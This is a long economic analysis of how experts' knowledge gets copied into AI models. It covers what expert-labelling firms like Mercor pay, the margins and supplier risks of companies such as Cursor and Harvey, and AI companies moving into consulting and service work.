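Most experts seem to earn much less from this work than the rates suggest. Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network has more than five million experts. But Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), in *When you go from $2 million a month*, estimate that just over 30,000 worked in a given week in May, and that Mercor paid them just over $2 million a day. That is about $470 a week each on average, or five and a half hours' work at $85 an hour.

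Mercor's revenue overstates what experts earn because it counts everything customers pay, before Mercor pays the experts. Sacra estimates that it reached $3 billion a year at the end of October, four times the level ten months earlier. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that about two-thirds goes to experts. They therefore receive about $2 billion a year, roughly 1.5% of the combined run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic. Experts also sell through other companies, so the total is higher.

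Mercor expects to keep a larger share of what customers pay. Its gross margin was 33% in the second quarter, and it forecasts 46% next year and 56% in 2030. At 56%, experts would receive at most $44 of every $100, down from about $67.

Mercor's competitors include Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake AI and Snorkel AI. Investors valued Snorkel at $3.5 billion in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*) and Mercor at $20 billion in November. Mercor depends heavily on a few customers, since model companies provided 91% of its revenue in the first half of the year. It lost one of them, Meta, because of a data breach (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). It is now looking for customers among Chinese model developers (The Information, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). Since most of the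 best open-weight models are Chinese, some of this expertise may end up in models that anyone can download.

### A one-off fee against a yearly income

Suppose 5,000 advisers each sell 150 valuation reports a year and end up $500 better off per report than if they had spent the time on other work. That is $75,000 a year each, or $375 million for the whole profession.

A model company then buys 1,000 valuation tasks with rubrics. Each takes an adviser ten hours to write and check, at $400 an hour, so the company pays $4 million. If the trained model can do the whole job, and several companies sell one like it, the advisers lose the $375 million every year. The $4 million is about 1% of their first-year loss.

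The fee is so low because the company is paying for advisers' hours, not for the scarcity of their knowledge. An adviser who does 200 hours of this work receives $80,000, which is $50,000 more than she would have earned at her usual $150 an hour. Once the model arrives, she loses $75,000 a year, so she ends up worse off only if her own work makes it arrive more than eight months sooner. Her work has almost no effect on the timing, because 4,999 other advisers could write the same tasks. Each adviser therefore gains by accepting, even though they would all be better off if everyone refused.

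A royalty would spread the payments over time. At $5 a report, the profession would receive $3.75 million a year. But a rival model company that had bought its tasks outright wouldn't owe the royalty and could charge less.

The example assumes that the model learns the whole job. If it learns only the drafting, the adviser may come out ahead.

### Instruction files

Firms can also write their expertise down in an instruction file, which an agent reads at the start of a job. The file describes in ordinary text how the firm does a task, including which accounts to reconcile first, which discount rate to use for a small shop, and when to stop and ask a partner. The file doesn't change the model, so rival firms that use the same model don't benefit from it.

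An instruction file mostly moves knowledge from employees to their employer. If the adviser writes one for her own practice, she can take on more work and still owns what she knows. If a senior employee writes one, junior staff can use it and the firm keeps it after she leaves. She has more leverage to ask for a raise before she writes it than afterwards. The firm also takes a risk, because a departing employee can copy a few pages of text much more easily than a rival can hire away a whole team.

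A firm can go further and train an open-weight model on its own work. Foody recommends this, and Mercor sells the rubrics and tests needed for the training. The firm then owns a model with its expertise built in, but it has to pay for the training and may need to repeat it when a better open-weight model comes out. Narayanan and Kapur point out that instructions and customised models can also tie a firm to a supplier if they exist only in that supplier's product.

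### Records of customers' work

Every time the adviser corrects a model's draft, she creates an example of bad work next to a better version. Model companies could learn a great deal from millions of such corrections, but their contracts with businesses usually prevent it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite these contracts as one reason model companies may not be able to do what Google did in search, where more users led to better results, which attracted more users.

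Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, but people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. A trainee who pastes a client's financial records into a personal account may therefore be letting OpenAI train on data that the firm's contract protects.

Customers find it hard to check whether a model company keeps its promises. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on it with a mathematician at Anthropic, and had put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. He asked whether OpenAI had trained on them, stressing that he wasn't accusing anyone. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem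 With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next day, it said it was impossible that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months had influenced the system. Willison (2026) complains in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that it isn't clear what companies mean when they say they use data to improve their models.

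Some large customers have limited what they share. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) says that Nvidia uses Anthropic's models only for less sensitive tasks, and that the consultancy Booz Allen has barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Customers had objected when Anthropic began keeping usage logs for its Fable model for 30 days, which it said was to guard against attacks. Keeping logs isn't the same as training on them, but Palantir wanted an irrevocable promise that Anthropic would keep nothing, a term that a sole practitioner can't negotiate.

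Narayanan and Kapur doubt that contracts will protect a whole sector, since a model company needs only one customer in each sector to share its data. A customer might agree because it would bear only a small part of the sector's loss. In the advisers' case, a firm with 50 of the 5,000 advisers would bear 1% of the profession's loss, or $3.75 million a year. If a model company paid it $5 million a year for its records, the firm would gain $1.25 million a year, while the other advisers would lose about $371 million.

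The firm's records contain private information about its clients, so it would need their permission, and some would leave if they found out. The records show what the firm did but not whether it was right, so someone would still have to check the work. One firm's records would show how the profession generally works, but not what other firms know about their own clients. And if individual advisers are already selling tasks by the hour, a model company may not need the firm's records.

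Lessons can also spread without anyone handing over records. Foody says of Mercor's work for model companies and for other businesses, "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." He doesn't say that Mercor shares clients' data, but a contract that only forbids training on data may not cover what a supplier's staff learn from the work.

### What is hard to copy

Some knowledge is hard to copy because nobody has written it down. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on simulated tax work. In one case, a woman who moved out of her home in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that she could exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax on either date, but didn't mention that she would lose the exclusion if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. A good adviser would have warned her without being asked. Now that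 Surge has described the mistake, anyone can add the warning to a rubric, so unwritten knowledge protects experts only until somebody notices what the model is missing.

Local facts are harder to copy because an expert at another firm can't supply them. Foody counts a company's own way of doing things as something no model has in advance, though a model may still be able to find it. When Mercor (2026) revised its test, it hid information about each imaginary firm's conventions in files such as emails, and the models had to look for it. So outsiders can't supply a firm's conventions, but the firm's own agent can learn them from its files. The agent can't learn what the bakery's owner told the adviser on the phone until she makes a note of it.

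Knowledge that goes out of date has to be copied again. If each year a fifth of the 1,000 valuation tasks become obsolete, replacing them costs the model company $800,000. That gives a few advisers some regular work but is far too little to replace the profession's income. A model can also look up a new tax rule on the day it is published, but for a while, people who deal with the tax office every week will know more than the model about how the office applies the rule in practice.

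Licences and legal responsibility protect a profession's income even after a model has learned its skills, because a client such as a bank may insist on a report signed by someone it can sue. They don't protect every adviser's job. If a report takes one hour to check and sign instead of four hours to write, 1,250 advisers can do the work of 5,000, unless their professional body limits how many reports each may sign. Governments can also change licensing rules, and clients who see how cheap the drafts have become will probably press them to.

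### Signs that a job is being copied

Job advertisements are an early sign that expertise is being copied into models, because they often name the tasks. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* lists a Mercor job at $80–90 an hour for someone to design and review tests of how well models interpret mineral exploration data. Geophysicists who interpret this data for a living should expect models to get better at it.

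Public tests are another sign of whether expertise can be copied into a model. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more test questions. By that standard, tests cover 33 of 48 business and financial occupations and 5 of 7 legal ones, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. The occupation counts overstate coverage because only 924 of 18,797 tasks (about 5%) are covered, so most of the work in a "covered" occupation may be untested. The map also understates coverage because it leaves out private training data. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* says the company licenses more than 50,000 ready-made tasks.

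The adviser's own corrections are better evidence about her job. She could record every change she makes to the model's drafts, then compare the totals when a new model comes out. For 20 reports with each model, her record might look like this:

| What she corrected | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| General rules of valuation | 18 | 3 |
| Her own firm's conventions | 9 | 8 |
| Rules that had recently changed | 5 | 4 |
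| Facts the client had told her in person | 6 | 6 |
| Something the client should have asked about | 4 | 4 |

The new model has learned most of the general rules, so she can't expect clients to keep paying her for knowing them. An instruction file would probably cover her firm's conventions without helping her competitors. She should spend more time with clients, since the corrections in the last two rows depend on knowing the clients.

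The number of corrections can also fall because she trusts the model more and reads its drafts less carefully. To check, she could ask a colleague to add a few mistakes to some of the drafts and see how many she catches.

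## Judging firms built on other companies' models

An adviser who has learned where models go wrong on valuations can build a program that prevents those mistakes and sell it to other advisers. She would then run an application company, and her income would depend on how much revenue was left after she paid for the model and how long her customers stayed, rather than on her own hours.

### What is left of a subscription

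The maker of the tax program in the earlier example charges $20 a return and spends $4 of that on tokens. Suppose it handles 100,000 returns a year and spends another $4 on support and hosting for each one. It also spends $900,000 a year on programmers, sales staff and rent, however many returns it handles.

| What happens | Price | Tokens | Gross margin | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $20 | $4 | 60% | $300,000 |
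| The model company halves its token price | $20 | $2 | 70% | $500,000 |
| Rival programs then pass the saving on | $18 | $2 | 67% | $300,000 |
| The model company sells its own program for $10, and the maker matches it | $10 | $4 | 20% | −$700,000 |
| The maker stays at $20 and loses half its customers | $20 | $4 | 60% | −$300,000 |

Cheaper tokens raise the maker's profit only until its rivals, who save the same $2, cut their prices. After that, the gain goes to the tax advisers or their clients. The gross margin is still higher than at the start, because the same $12 of gross profit is now a larger share of a lower price. In the last row, the gross margin is unchanged even though half the customers have left.

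A competing program from the supplier does far more damage. The $4 of tokens costs a supplier with Anthropic's margins only about 60 cents. If it charges $10 a return, it has $5.40 left after support and hosting, while the maker has $2. The maker's best defence is to buy from several model companies.

Tokens account for a fifth of the price in this example, but they can account for nearly all of it in coding. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, sold an individual plan for $20 a month, according to Oninvest. In mid-2025 it replaced a limit on requests with a fixed amount of model use, charged at the suppliers' list prices. Simplify, a jobs site, estimated that $20 covered roughly 225 requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4, or about 9 cents each. At that rate, a subscriber who made 500 requests would use about $44 of model time on a $20 plan. Some customers used up their allowance after a few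 prompts, and Cursor's chief executive apologised and offered refunds.

A company that sells customers $20 of model use for $20 makes money only if customers don't use it all, suppliers give it a discount, or it can answer some requests with a cheaper model of its own.

### Cursor, from $400 million to $60 billion

Cursor's founders were expert programmers who built it for other programmers. Komo's *How much has Anysphere raised?* traces the valuation of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, from $400 million in August 2024. The run rates below come from the same page.

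| | Run rate | Valuation | Valuation divided by run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2024 | $0.1 billion | $2.5 billion | 25 |
| June 2025 | $0.5 billion | $9.9 billion | 20 |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | $29.3 billion | 29 |
| June 2026 | about $4 billion | $60 billion | 15 |

During this growth, Anthropic, Cursor's most important supplier, became its most dangerous rival. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. By late 2025, Claude Code had a higher run rate than Cursor, according to Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority.

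Cursor was also selling its product for less than it cost to provide. The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin* reported a gross margin of −23% for the quarter ending in January 2026, meaning Cursor spent $123 serving customers for every $100 they paid. The margin had turned positive by about April, though Asplund still put it at around −20% at the time of the sale in June. Komo mentions a slight profit.

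Different definitions of gross margin may explain part of the disagreement. According to The Information, some startups, including Cursor, record part of their model costs as marketing. Suppose a company takes $100 from subscribers and spends $95 serving them and $20 serving free users. Its gross margin is 5% if it counts the $20 as marketing and −15% if it doesn't, though it loses the same amount either way.

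SpaceX merged in February with xAI, Elon Musk's AI model company, which makes Grok. In April it agreed on an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and it exercised the option in June. Asplund explains the deal as an exchange, since Cursor needed computers to train its own model and xAI wanted Cursor's records of how developers edit and complete code. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX also wanted a coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

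The $60 billion price is a poor measure of what Cursor's business was worth on its own, because SpaceX paid in its own shares. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), a sceptical note, calculated that the stock market listing valued SpaceX at 125 times its 2025 revenue. A company with shares that expensive can afford to pay 15 times revenue for another. SpaceX's market value also doubled between April and June, so the price fell from 5% of the company to about 2%.

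According to Ehsan (2026) in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, SpaceX recorded a purchase price of $42.5 billion and another $23.4 billion in share awards that employees earn by staying. More than a third of the total therefore pays for the staff's future work. The sellers' gain also depends on when they sell their SpaceX shares, which closed on 30 November 39% below their peak.

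SpaceX's accounts confirm Cursor's sales. Cursor brought in $608 million between 14 August, when the deal closed, and 30 September, an annual run rate of about $4.6 billion. The run rate had doubled between February and June, but it seems to have grown by only about 15% over the summer.

### When the supplier can leave

On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and wouldn't give it new ones before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI said it couldn't trust Musk's companies to keep to OpenAI's terms, since Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them.

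OpenAI was giving up a lot of money by ending its partnership with Cursor. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI ends a Cursor partnership it valued at more than $1B* (2026), summarising a report in WIRED, says that Cursor was one of OpenAI's five biggest customers at the start of the year. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. An OpenAI manager objected that revenue can't be judged from the number of tokens.

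Both sides could be right. A company with annualized revenue of $4 billion and a gross margin of −20% spends $4.8 billion a year on serving customers, so $1 billion is about a fifth of its serving costs. That fifth would pay for a twentieth of the tokens if those tokens cost about five times as much as the rest, and the best models easily cost that much more than small ones.

Cursor had prepared for losing a supplier. It was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI unit, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. The deadline passed without a cut-off, and by 3 December OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed a new deal, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) reported. OpenAI presumably wanted the revenue, and SpaceX had promised its customers a choice of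 models. Neither could leave without losing something, and the bargaining theory described earlier predicts that companies in roughly this position will split the gains.

Windsurf, a smaller coding tool, had less bargaining power. Anthropic cut off its access to Anthropic's models in June 2025 with less than five days' notice, according to the software vendor Beam AI, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. The next month Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and Cognition, which makes a coding agent, bought what remained. Windsurf might have been broken up anyway, but a company with $82 million in annualized revenue can't replace a main supplier within a week.

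### Specialists in law and medicine

Harvey sells AI tools to law firms, Abridge writes up doctors' conversations with patients, and OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions from medical research. Domain experts founded two of the three. Winston Weinberg, a litigator, started Harvey with the AI researcher Gabriel Pereyra, and the cardiologist Shiv Rao founded Abridge. Daniel Nadler, who started OpenEvidence with the machine-learning researcher Zachary Ziegler, had previously built a company that analysed financial data.

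Investors valued Abridge at $5.3 billion in June 2025, Harvey at $8 billion that December and OpenEvidence at $12 billion in January 2026. These valuations come from private funding rounds and don't measure profit margins. Outside investors own much of such companies. Founders who sell a fifth of the company in each of five rounds keep about 33% between them. Organisations in the field sometimes buy shares, as the Pittsburgh hospital system UPMC did in Abridge, but a doctor who corrects the software's notes every day normally gets none.

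Harvey's costs are unusually hard to predict. *The Case for Specialized AI* (Chen and Burch, 2026) reports that Harvey makes 30 to 1,500 model calls to answer one question, because it splits the work into steps such as finding cases and checking citations. If a call costs one cent, a question costs between 30 cents and $15. A law firm paying a flat fee could be very profitable for Harvey or lose it money, depending on what the firm's lawyers ask.

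Harvey also trained a model on American case law with OpenAI, and lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. That result is weak evidence of Harvey's position now, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and general models have improved greatly at legal work. Such a lead can disappear quickly, as one did in medicine. Chen and Burch cite Med-PaLM 2, a Google model adapted for medicine, which scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Within months, Microsoft researchers got about 90% on the same test from GPT-4, which had no special medical training, by improving the instructions they gave it.

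So a specialist firm can't rely on having a better model. It has to own something else that customers need.

### What protects a margin

Chen and Burch, of the investment firm Contrary, think expertise can protect a company. An expert's judgement can shape a program's defaults and the order of its steps, which they consider hard for a general product to copy. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) takes nearly the opposite view. It lists knowledge and expertise among the advantages that used to look permanent and are now fragile, and expects companies to reach similar levels of technology within two or three years because they have access to the same models.

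The evidence on training models with experts' marking schemes supports BCG's view of general professional knowledge, but Chen and Burch may be right about a firm's own procedures, which outsiders can't easily see.

**Own data.** BCG thinks the data a company has stored is losing value, but the data its product keeps generating helps it improve the product and attract more users. Its example is Visa, which processes more than 257 billion transactions a year and uses them to detect fraud. Cursor also had fresh data, from millions of edits, but it was losing money on its customers when Claude Code overtook it. The data helped Cursor find a buyer and train a model, but didn't make subscribers pay more than the service cost.

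A regulatory licence keeps competitors out, and BCG credits regulation with helping shareholders in financial services keep most of the gains from AI. But the licence holder doesn't always get the profit. The American financial company Chime deals with customers and earns fees when they use their cards, while the licensed banks behind it hold the deposits. A clinic could similarly end up supplying its licence cheaply to another company's app.

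**A place in daily work.** How much work it takes to leave a product matters, not how many hours a day people use it. BCG's example of a product with a place in daily work is Aladdin, BlackRock's portfolio management system, which customers have built their work around. Programmers also used Cursor all day, but they could easily leave it. SpaceX renamed Cursor Grok Build on 30 November, and the tool can import settings from Claude Code and continue work begun there or in Codex, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). These features help it win customers, but they also show how little holds customers to any of these tools.

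Another company may also control the software that a firm's customers use every day. Doctors want Abridge's notes to appear in the hospital's record system, which in many large American hospitals comes from Epic. Epic announced its own AI note-writing in August 2025.

**Customers' trust.** People who trust a supplier will pay for advice they could get more cheaply elsewhere, at least for a while. BCG warns of "hollowing", in which customers stay but the profitable work goes to someone else. A new owner can also change the conditions that trust depends on. Ehsan points out that developers liked Cursor partly because it favoured no model company, and it now carries the name of one company's model. SpaceX has kept Anthropic's, Google's and open-weight models in the product, but a rival of SpaceX might still hesitate to let its programmers use Cursor.

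None of these features is enough alone. A company is in a much stronger position if its customers would find it expensive to leave and its model bill is a small part of the price. The tax program has a small model bill, but its customers may not find it expensive to leave. Cursor had neither advantage.

### The $2 trillion fall in software

Older software companies had several of these advantages, but their share prices fell anyway. BCG estimates that the fall has removed about $2 trillion from the market value of established business software companies. That is nearly as much as the latest valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but there is no reason to think the money moved from the software companies to those two.

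Software companies often charge for each employee who uses the product, so one fear is that they will lose revenue if AI lets customers do the same work with fewer employees. Another is that new companies will take the most profitable part of the job and leave the older supplier with the difficult cases. BCG names Sierra and Decagon, which sell AI agents for customer service and charge for each request they resolve.

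Falling share prices don't show that profits have fallen. If investors used to pay 40 times a company's yearly earnings and now pay 25 times, its value drops by 37.5% even if its earnings stay the same. BCG says the fears about IT services, media and outsourcing firms have not yet shown up in their reported earnings. It doesn't say this about software, so its $2 trillion figure doesn't show whether software profits have fallen.

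Earnings would lag in any case. Suppose a software company has $100 million in revenue and $75 million in costs, and sells three-year contracts, a third of which expire each year. AI then lets customers bargain for 30% off when they renew. With no new customers and no cuts in costs, the accounts would look like this:

| | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 million | $25 million |
| Year 1 | $90 million | $15 million |
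| Year 2 | $80 million | $5 million |
| Year 3 | $70 million | −$5 million |

Investors who expected this would sell before the first renewal, but so would investors who were wrong about the discounts, so the share price alone can't show whether they sold out of foresight or panic. Renewal prices would show this sooner than total revenue, which mixes old contracts with new ones.

### Why the success stories mislead

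Companies that fail leave few records. Chen and Burch mention that 73 companies launched similar products for chatting with PDF documents in a single week, and few people will write about them. Cognition's run rate reached $492 million in April 2026, but part of that came from buying Windsurf, so the successful company's figure includes revenue from one that failed.

One very successful firm can make a fund profitable even when most of the founders it backed get nothing. Suppose a hundred experts each start a firm with $5 million from the same fund, which takes half the shares. Ninety firms close, nine sell for $10 million each and one sells for $3 billion. The fund gets back about three times its money. Each expert had a 90% chance of getting nothing and gave up a salary in the meantime.

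Reports about these companies also tend to present run rates as revenue. Oninvest wrote that Cursor's "annual revenue" exceeded $4 billion shortly before the sale, but Cursor had never earned close to that much in any twelve months up to then. Based on its reported run rates, its revenue in 2025 was probably around $600 million, half its run rate at the end of the year.

Much of the published analysis comes from people with a financial interest in the subject. MVP's *Anysphere*, an undated note from a venture capital firm, describes the company as "high-margin", which is hard to reconcile with a margin of −23%. Contrary discloses that its clients may take positions in the companies it writes about. BCG sells advice to executives who are worried about AI. Chen and Burch argue that specialised products will succeed where general ones have failed. They cite a figure that companies abandoned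 42% of their AI projects in 2025, but that figure doesn't separate specialised projects from general ones.

MVP also praises Anysphere's strong net revenue retention, which compares what last year's customers pay now with what they paid then. This figure can be high even when many customers leave. If 100 customers pay the same amount, and 40 leave while the other 60 double their spending, net revenue retention is 120%. An expert who is thinking of starting, joining or investing in such a firm should ask how many of the customers from two years ago still pay, and how much the firm spends on models per customer, including those on free plans.

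## Seeing when AI companies enter the experts' own business

Anthropic sold models to Cursor and then competed with it through Claude Code. In July 2026, Narayanan and Kapur argued that model companies will do something similar across most office work, because selling tokens won't pay back what the industry is spending.

By one estimate, investment in AI infrastructure will reach $4–8 trillion by the early 2030s. If competition holds the net margin on tokens to 5%, which is still more than airlines usually earn, AI companies would need $16–32 trillion of revenue a year to recover that money within five years. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world economy, so they can't make up for low margins by selling more tokens.

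An AI company could avoid being a commodity supplier by gaining a monopoly, but Narayanan and Kapur think it highly implausible that one company will pull so far ahead that its rivals stop mattering. The other option is to sell something closer to the customer's finished work. IBM did this when computer hardware became a commodity, turning itself into a services company and eventually selling its PC division to Lenovo. Telecoms companies tried for years to be more than "dumb pipes", but failed.

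### From tokens to digital workers

Narayanan and Kapur describe the AI business as a stack with tokens near the bottom. Above them are products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, which customers don't swap as easily as the models inside them. ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, while Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 still came mainly from selling access to its models. The next layer is software that works with a company's own records, and at the top are "digital workers", agents that a business would treat as members of staff. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first such release from a major AI company.

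A model company gains from selling digital workers instead of tokens because customers then compare the price with something more expensive. An accounting firm that compares tokens with other tokens pays $20 a report. If it compares a digital worker with a trainee who costs $70,000 a year, it might pay $30,000, even if the tokens cost only $3,000.

But competition would push that price down too unless the digital worker was hard to replace, and Narayanan and Kapur think it would be. After a year of working in every team, it would have information about the firm that nobody had written down, and would become an employee that "effectively cannot be fired". They expect businesses to resist digital workers for that reason.

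### What would keep customers from leaving

Business software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, largely because customers find their products hard to leave. Narayanan and Kapur looked at these companies' methods for keeping margins high, which they call moats, and asked which would work for AI.

The AI company strategy most relevant to digital workers is embedding products in firms' daily work. A firm that uses an AI product every day builds up stored conversations, uploaded documents, custom instructions, tests and automated procedures around it. These are hard to replace, even if the underlying model may be easy to replace. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to embed their products, with uncertain results so far. Most company data sits in older systems such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, which the model companies largely can't reach. The model companies could instead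 try to control the software that coordinates a firm's agents, but open standards may keep that software easy to swap.

The ecosystems around AI companies' products are weak at present. Windows became more valuable as more people wrote programs for it, and AI companies would like add-ons to do the same for their products. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT was unsuccessful, and Narayanan and Kapur think Claude has too few plugins to make it hard for users to leave.

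Model companies already try to keep customers through multi-year contracts, minimum spending commitments and prepaid credits. These may not hold large customers for long, because experienced buyers will insist on being able to leave and competition authorities can easily spot such clauses. Bundling is more powerful. Microsoft can add its Copilot assistant to the office software a firm already pays for, and Google can do the same with Gemini, so the AI seems free. OpenAI and Anthropic have no office suite to bundle with their assistants.

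Habit makes users less likely to switch products. They get worse at doing the job unaided and better at getting results from one company's agents. Some also become attached to a model's manner, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested its removal. Buyers who can't judge the quality of work even afterwards will also tend to stay with a name they trust, as clients do with lawyers. Narayanan and Kapur consider this last effect speculative, but it would fit valuation reports, whose mistakes may not show for years.

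Pricing by outcome lets an AI company collect more from the customers it keeps, though it doesn't stop customers from leaving. AI saves the adviser $880 on each report, so a supplier that took a fifth of that would receive $176 instead of $20. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has written that revenue should "scale with the value of intelligence".

The fee would depend on what the adviser told the supplier, though. If she said a report used to take eight hours rather than ten, the apparent saving would fall to $580 and the fee to $116. Narayanan and Kapur think outcome pricing is unlikely to spread soon, because model companies don't yet have the systems or the staff inside customers' businesses to check such figures. The services companies that OpenAI and Anthropic have set up could change that, and The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*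 shows that one of them is already trying to charge for results.

### The ventures and who owns them

| Business | What it does | What the model company owns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo) | Builds AI systems inside customers' organisations | OpenAI has a majority and control |
| Ode | The same, for mid-sized companies | Anthropic has a minority stake |
| Thrive Holdings | Accounting and IT services | OpenAI has a stake of undisclosed size |
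| Coefficient Bio | AI research for biotechnology | Anthropic bought the company |
| Ginkgo Bioworks | Runs an automated laboratory and sells biological products | No disclosed claim on sales from its work with OpenAI |

OpenAI (2026) announced DeployCo in May, with more than $4 billion of initial investment and 19 partners, including private equity firms and consultancies. DeployCo's engineers look for the places where AI could help a customer most, choose a few with the customer's managers, then work inside the organisation to connect OpenAI's models to its data and procedures. DeployCo began by agreeing to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 such staff, and added Northslope in July, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*.

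OpenAI gave its investors unusual terms, with a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and a cap on their profits, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026). Axios' earlier *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026) described the guarantee as a 17.5% gain for investors who leave after five years. If that is the total gain, $100 becomes $117.50, or about 3.3% a year. If it is a yearly return, $100 becomes $224. On a $4 billion investment, the two guarantees differ by over $4 billion, and OpenAI would have to cover any shortfall.

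Anthropic has a smaller share of its own venture. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) named Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs as partners but gave no ownership figures. Axios reported that the venture started with $1.5 billion and that Anthropic's stake was about equal to those of the lead investors. Peterson cites a report that Anthropic committed about $300 million, which would make its share about a fifth. If the venture paid out $100 million in profit, Anthropic would receive about $20 million, plus whatever the customers spent on Claude.

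The venture took the name Ode in July (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*) and has since bought a consultancy (Hornstein, *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*). Google is also hiring engineers to work with customers (Liang, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers as AI focus shifts*).

Anthropic's announcement uses a group of medical practices as an example of the work. Clinicians explain where their time goes and what good care requires, and engineers build tools based on what they say. The clinicians would have more time for patients. The venture would receive the fee, although much of the knowledge in the tools would come from the clinicians.

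OpenAI's stake in Thrive Holdings, announced in December 2025, comes closest to the adviser's own business. Thrive's accounting firms sell to the same sort of clients as she does, so OpenAI can share in the profit from accounting work without selling any itself. She can tell whether a model company is becoming her competitor by looking at who it bills, directly or through a firm it partly owns. It is a supplier if it bills her and a rival if it bills her clients. By this test, Anthropic is still a supplier when it offers plugins for financial services and insurance firms.

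In science, the AI companies' partners seem to have kept the sales so far. GPT-5 proposed experiments for making proteins more cheaply, Ginkgo's laboratory ran them, and the partners reported a 40% lower production cost for one protein system. Ginkgo then began selling a mixture based on the work. Peterson found no public terms that would give OpenAI a royalty. Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million, which brings such research in-house, but the reports mention no drug candidate yet. In the opposite direction, the robot maker Figure replaced OpenAI's models with its own because it needed models built around its hardware.

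### How much money services could make

Peterson used Accenture, one of the world's largest consultancies, to judge how much services could help AI companies justify their valuations. In its 2025 financial year, Accenture had $69.7 billion of revenue and $10.9 billion of cash left after running costs and equipment. Under Peterson's stricter assumptions, OpenAI needs $330 billion of cash a year by the tenth year to justify its spring valuation, and Anthropic needs $367 billion. A business the size of Accenture would supply about 3% of either figure.

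Service work also leaves less cash from each dollar of sales. Accenture kept 15.6% of its revenue as cash, while ServiceNow, which sells business software by subscription, kept 34.5%. At Accenture's rate, OpenAI would need about $2.1 trillion of service revenue to generate $330 billion in cash. Part of ServiceNow's advantage comes from paying staff in shares. If share-based pay counts as a cost, the margins fall to 12.6% for Accenture and 19.7% for ServiceNow.

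But a model company may not need the service work to be very profitable. Suppose it does a $1 million project at Accenture's margin and makes $156,000. If the finished system uses $500,000 of tokens a year, a model company with Anthropic's 85% gross margin has $425,000 a year left for research and other costs. It could lose money on the project and still profit overall, which a consultancy without its own model couldn't afford to do. Peterson presumes Anthropic hopes for something like this from its plan to spend $100 million training 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027. That is $10,000 per engineer, which token sales could repay quickly.

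The sums work only if customers keep using the same company's models after the engineers leave.

### How experience ties a firm to one model

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, studied how a firm can become tied to a model company without a contract forcing it to stay. In the first period of their theory, one company sells a model, and a firm adapts it by writing instructions, connecting its data and testing the results. In the second, a competing AI company's model becomes available.

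The model company chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, η, meaning how much it publishes to help people adapt its model. The firm chooses how much effort, Q, to put into adapting it. More effort makes a better product, which people use more. The firm's costs are:

- First period: c · Q₁² / (1 + η₁)
- Second period, same model: c · Q₂² / [(1 + k · Q₁)(1 + η₂)]
- Second period, rival's model: c · Q₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂′)]

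Here c sets the general cost of the work, η₂′ is the rival's openness, and k is the strength of learning, or how much the firm learns about this particular model from its first-period work. That experience lowers the firm's costs only if the firm stays with the model. The tools the company published in the first period lower the cost of moving to the rival, because the firm can reuse some of them.

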